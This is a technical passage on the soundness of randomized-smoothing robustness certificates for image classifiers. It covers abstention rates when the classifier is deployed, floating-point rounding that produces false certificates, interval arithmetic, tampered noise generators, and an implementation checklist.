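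A stricter goal is for every certificate in the test set to be correct at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of images achieves this. For 10,000 images, each certificate is allowed a failure probability of $10^{-7}$, and the largest certifiable radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

### The deployed program is a different classifier

A certificate describes the vote over all possible noisy copies, but a deployed system can only sample that vote, often with far fewer copies than CERTIFY uses. With $\alpha=0.001$ and all votes going to two classes, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it has at least 67% of the votes from 100 copies, or about 51.7% from 10,000.

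The table gives the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$.

| Noisy copies | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the copies from 100 to 10,000 raises correct answers by four percentage points and wrong answers by seven, so most abstentions at 100 copies are on images the procedure would otherwise get wrong. The time per image rises a hundredfold, to 15 seconds.

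These rates are for unaltered images, and an attacker can raise them sharply with a shift just inside the certified radius. For the photograph with $p=0.948$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a shift of 0.8 can leave the panda with only 51% of the votes. PREDICT would then abstain more than 99% of the time with 100 copies, about 90% with 10,000, and less than 1% with 100,000. A program that returned the most common class among 100 copies would be wrong almost half the time. PREDICT returns a wrong class on at most 0.1% of calls, but an attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new chance at a wrong answer each time.

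Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winning class keeps a clear lead. To guarantee it a share $s$ of the votes, the Gaussian radius becomes

$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(s)\right)$$

With 100 copies, PREDICT returns the panda about 97% of the time if the panda keeps 75% of the votes. Requiring that share reduces the photograph's radius from 0.81 to 0.48. With 10,000 copies, a 53% share is enough for PREDICT to give an answer more than 99% of the time, and the radius is 0.78.

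### Rounding leaves traces of the original image

Under continuous Gaussian noise, any noisy copy of the original image could also have come from the shifted one. This does not hold in computer arithmetic, because single-precision numbers hold about seven significant digits and the computer rounds the sum of a brightness value and its noise. The possible rounded results depend on the original brightness, so a noisy value may be possible for one brightness and impossible for its neighbour.

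The effect is small in a single number but accumulates over an image. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, consider two CIFAR-10 images whose corresponding numbers differ by at most two brightness levels, with noise of $\sigma=1$. At half or more of the positions, a noisy value from one image has at most a 99% chance of being a value the other image could also produce. Over 1,536 such positions, the chance that the other image could produce the entire noisy copy is at most about two in ten million. With exact arithmetic, the two noise distributions would overlap by at least 83%.

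A classifier that detects these traces can therefore receive a false certificate. Voráček and Hein give an example with a single number as input and $\sigma=0.5$, where the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 although the answer changes at a distance of 0.82. They also built a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, yet each image has an altered version within distance 1 that gets the other answer. They warn that a dishonest supplier could use such a classifier to fake results on a known test set.

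These classifiers are artificial, and Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between standard and corrected certificates for ordinary trained networks. Still, no proof rules out the problem for a given network. Rounding errors are only about $10^{-8}$ in single precision and $10^{-4}$ in half precision, but the usual layer-by-layer upper bounds on how much a deep network can amplify a change range from $10^{30}$ to $10^{130}$, which is too large to show that the errors are harmless.

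### A sound way to draw the noise

Voráček and Hein's remedy is to round each noisy value to a whole brightness level before the network receives it. Rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, so the Gaussian formula still applies. Their program draws the rounded noise directly, by comparing a random 64-bit integer with thresholds computed in advance to sufficient precision. It then adds this noise to the brightness as a whole number, which avoids adding noise in floating-point arithmetic.

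The chance that the limited length of the integers affects any value in 100,000 noisy ImageNet images is less than four in a million. The program can also detect an affected draw and count it as a vote against the class. In the one-number example, the new procedure certifies 0.6, which is below the true distance of 0.82.

| Images | Copies | Standard | Sound, shared noise | Sound, new noise per image |
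|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Computing the thresholds takes another four to six minutes, but it only has to be done once. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius.

Sharing one set of noise vectors among all images reduces the method's computation to almost nothing. The guarantee for each image still holds, but failures are no longer independent across images, so the test-set formula of Cohen and colleagues does not apply. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of images still works, because the union bound does not need independence.

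The fast version requires inputs with a limited number of levels, such as ordinary image files. For other inputs, one can round the input to a grid, certify the rounded point, and subtract the distance between the two from the radius. With 3,072 numbers and a grid spacing of 0.001, this costs at most 0.028. (The paper gives 0.055, which is twice the correct value.)

### Rounding in the radius itself

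Rounding can also make the computed radius too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, tested this on linear classifiers, whose exact radius has a simple formula. For about half of the random classifiers with many input features, they found a point inside the computed radius that the classifier labeled differently. When they also allowed for rounding in the measured distance, the share fell to about 5%.

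Many of these errors are tiny, but extreme weights can make them large, so subtracting a fixed safety margin is not always enough. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every step, and they report the lower limit as the radius. With this method, the attacks on random linear classifiers never succeeded. For smoothing, interval arithmetic protects the conversion of $p$ into a radius, but it does not remove the traces that rounding leaves in the noisy copies.

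Jin and colleagues also report attacks that fool a smoothed classifier within the certified radius on up to 21% of handwritten digits. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They suspect that the attack counted a candidate as misclassified when a bare majority of sampled votes went to a wrong class, and that it tried many candidates without allowing for chance. The 21% is therefore poor evidence that rounding affects ordinary smoothed networks.

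### Flawed random numbers

A generator produces random-looking bits, and further code turns them into normally distributed noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) studied the effect of tampering with the generator. The study certified 500 CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma=0.25$ with 10,000 copies each, using noise that was slightly lopsided or had the wrong spread.

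Among images that kept the same predicted class, the strongest distortion raised the radius by more than half for 28%, and the mildest version of the same distortion did so for 9%. The largest increase was 81-fold, which is not typical. No radius in this experiment can exceed 0.80, so that image's true radius was below 0.01. Increases of 1.5 or 2 times matter more. When Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier, they found damaging changes within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of images and within twice the radius for 53%.

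The tampering hardly affected accuracy, so a user would not notice it from the predictions. Standard tests also missed much of it. Three of the 15 tests for random bits published by NIST, the US standards agency, caught every distortion when given a million bits. For the mildest distortions, these three became reliable only above about 100,000 bits, although NIST's minimum is 100. A test for normality on 5,000 values also missed the mildest distortion.

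Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several normality tests on about 100,000 values. The full NIST suite takes hours, which is too long for continuous checking. A single failed test does not prove tampering, since an unmodified generator also failed one of the normality tests. The sampler of Voráček and Hein does not protect against tampering, because it assumes that the random bits are fair.

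### Checklist for a sound implementation

1. Fix the noise before certifying, or certify that the choice of noise stays constant near the input.
2. Choose the class and any other settings from pilot copies, then compute the bound from new ones.
3. Set $\alpha$ in advance and divide it among all the bounds that the radius needs, including any margin for an estimated threshold.
4. Fix the number of copies, or use a confidence sequence to stop early.
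5. Use a proof for the worst shift. Treat the result of a numerical search as an estimate.
6. Make sure that the network's answer on one copy does not depend on other copies or earlier calls.
7. Draw rounded noise from random integers, apply the same rounding in the deployed system, and round the final radius down.
8. Test the noise that the network actually receives, as well as the bits from the generator.
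9. Report the deployed system's number of copies and abstention rate next to its certified accuracy.
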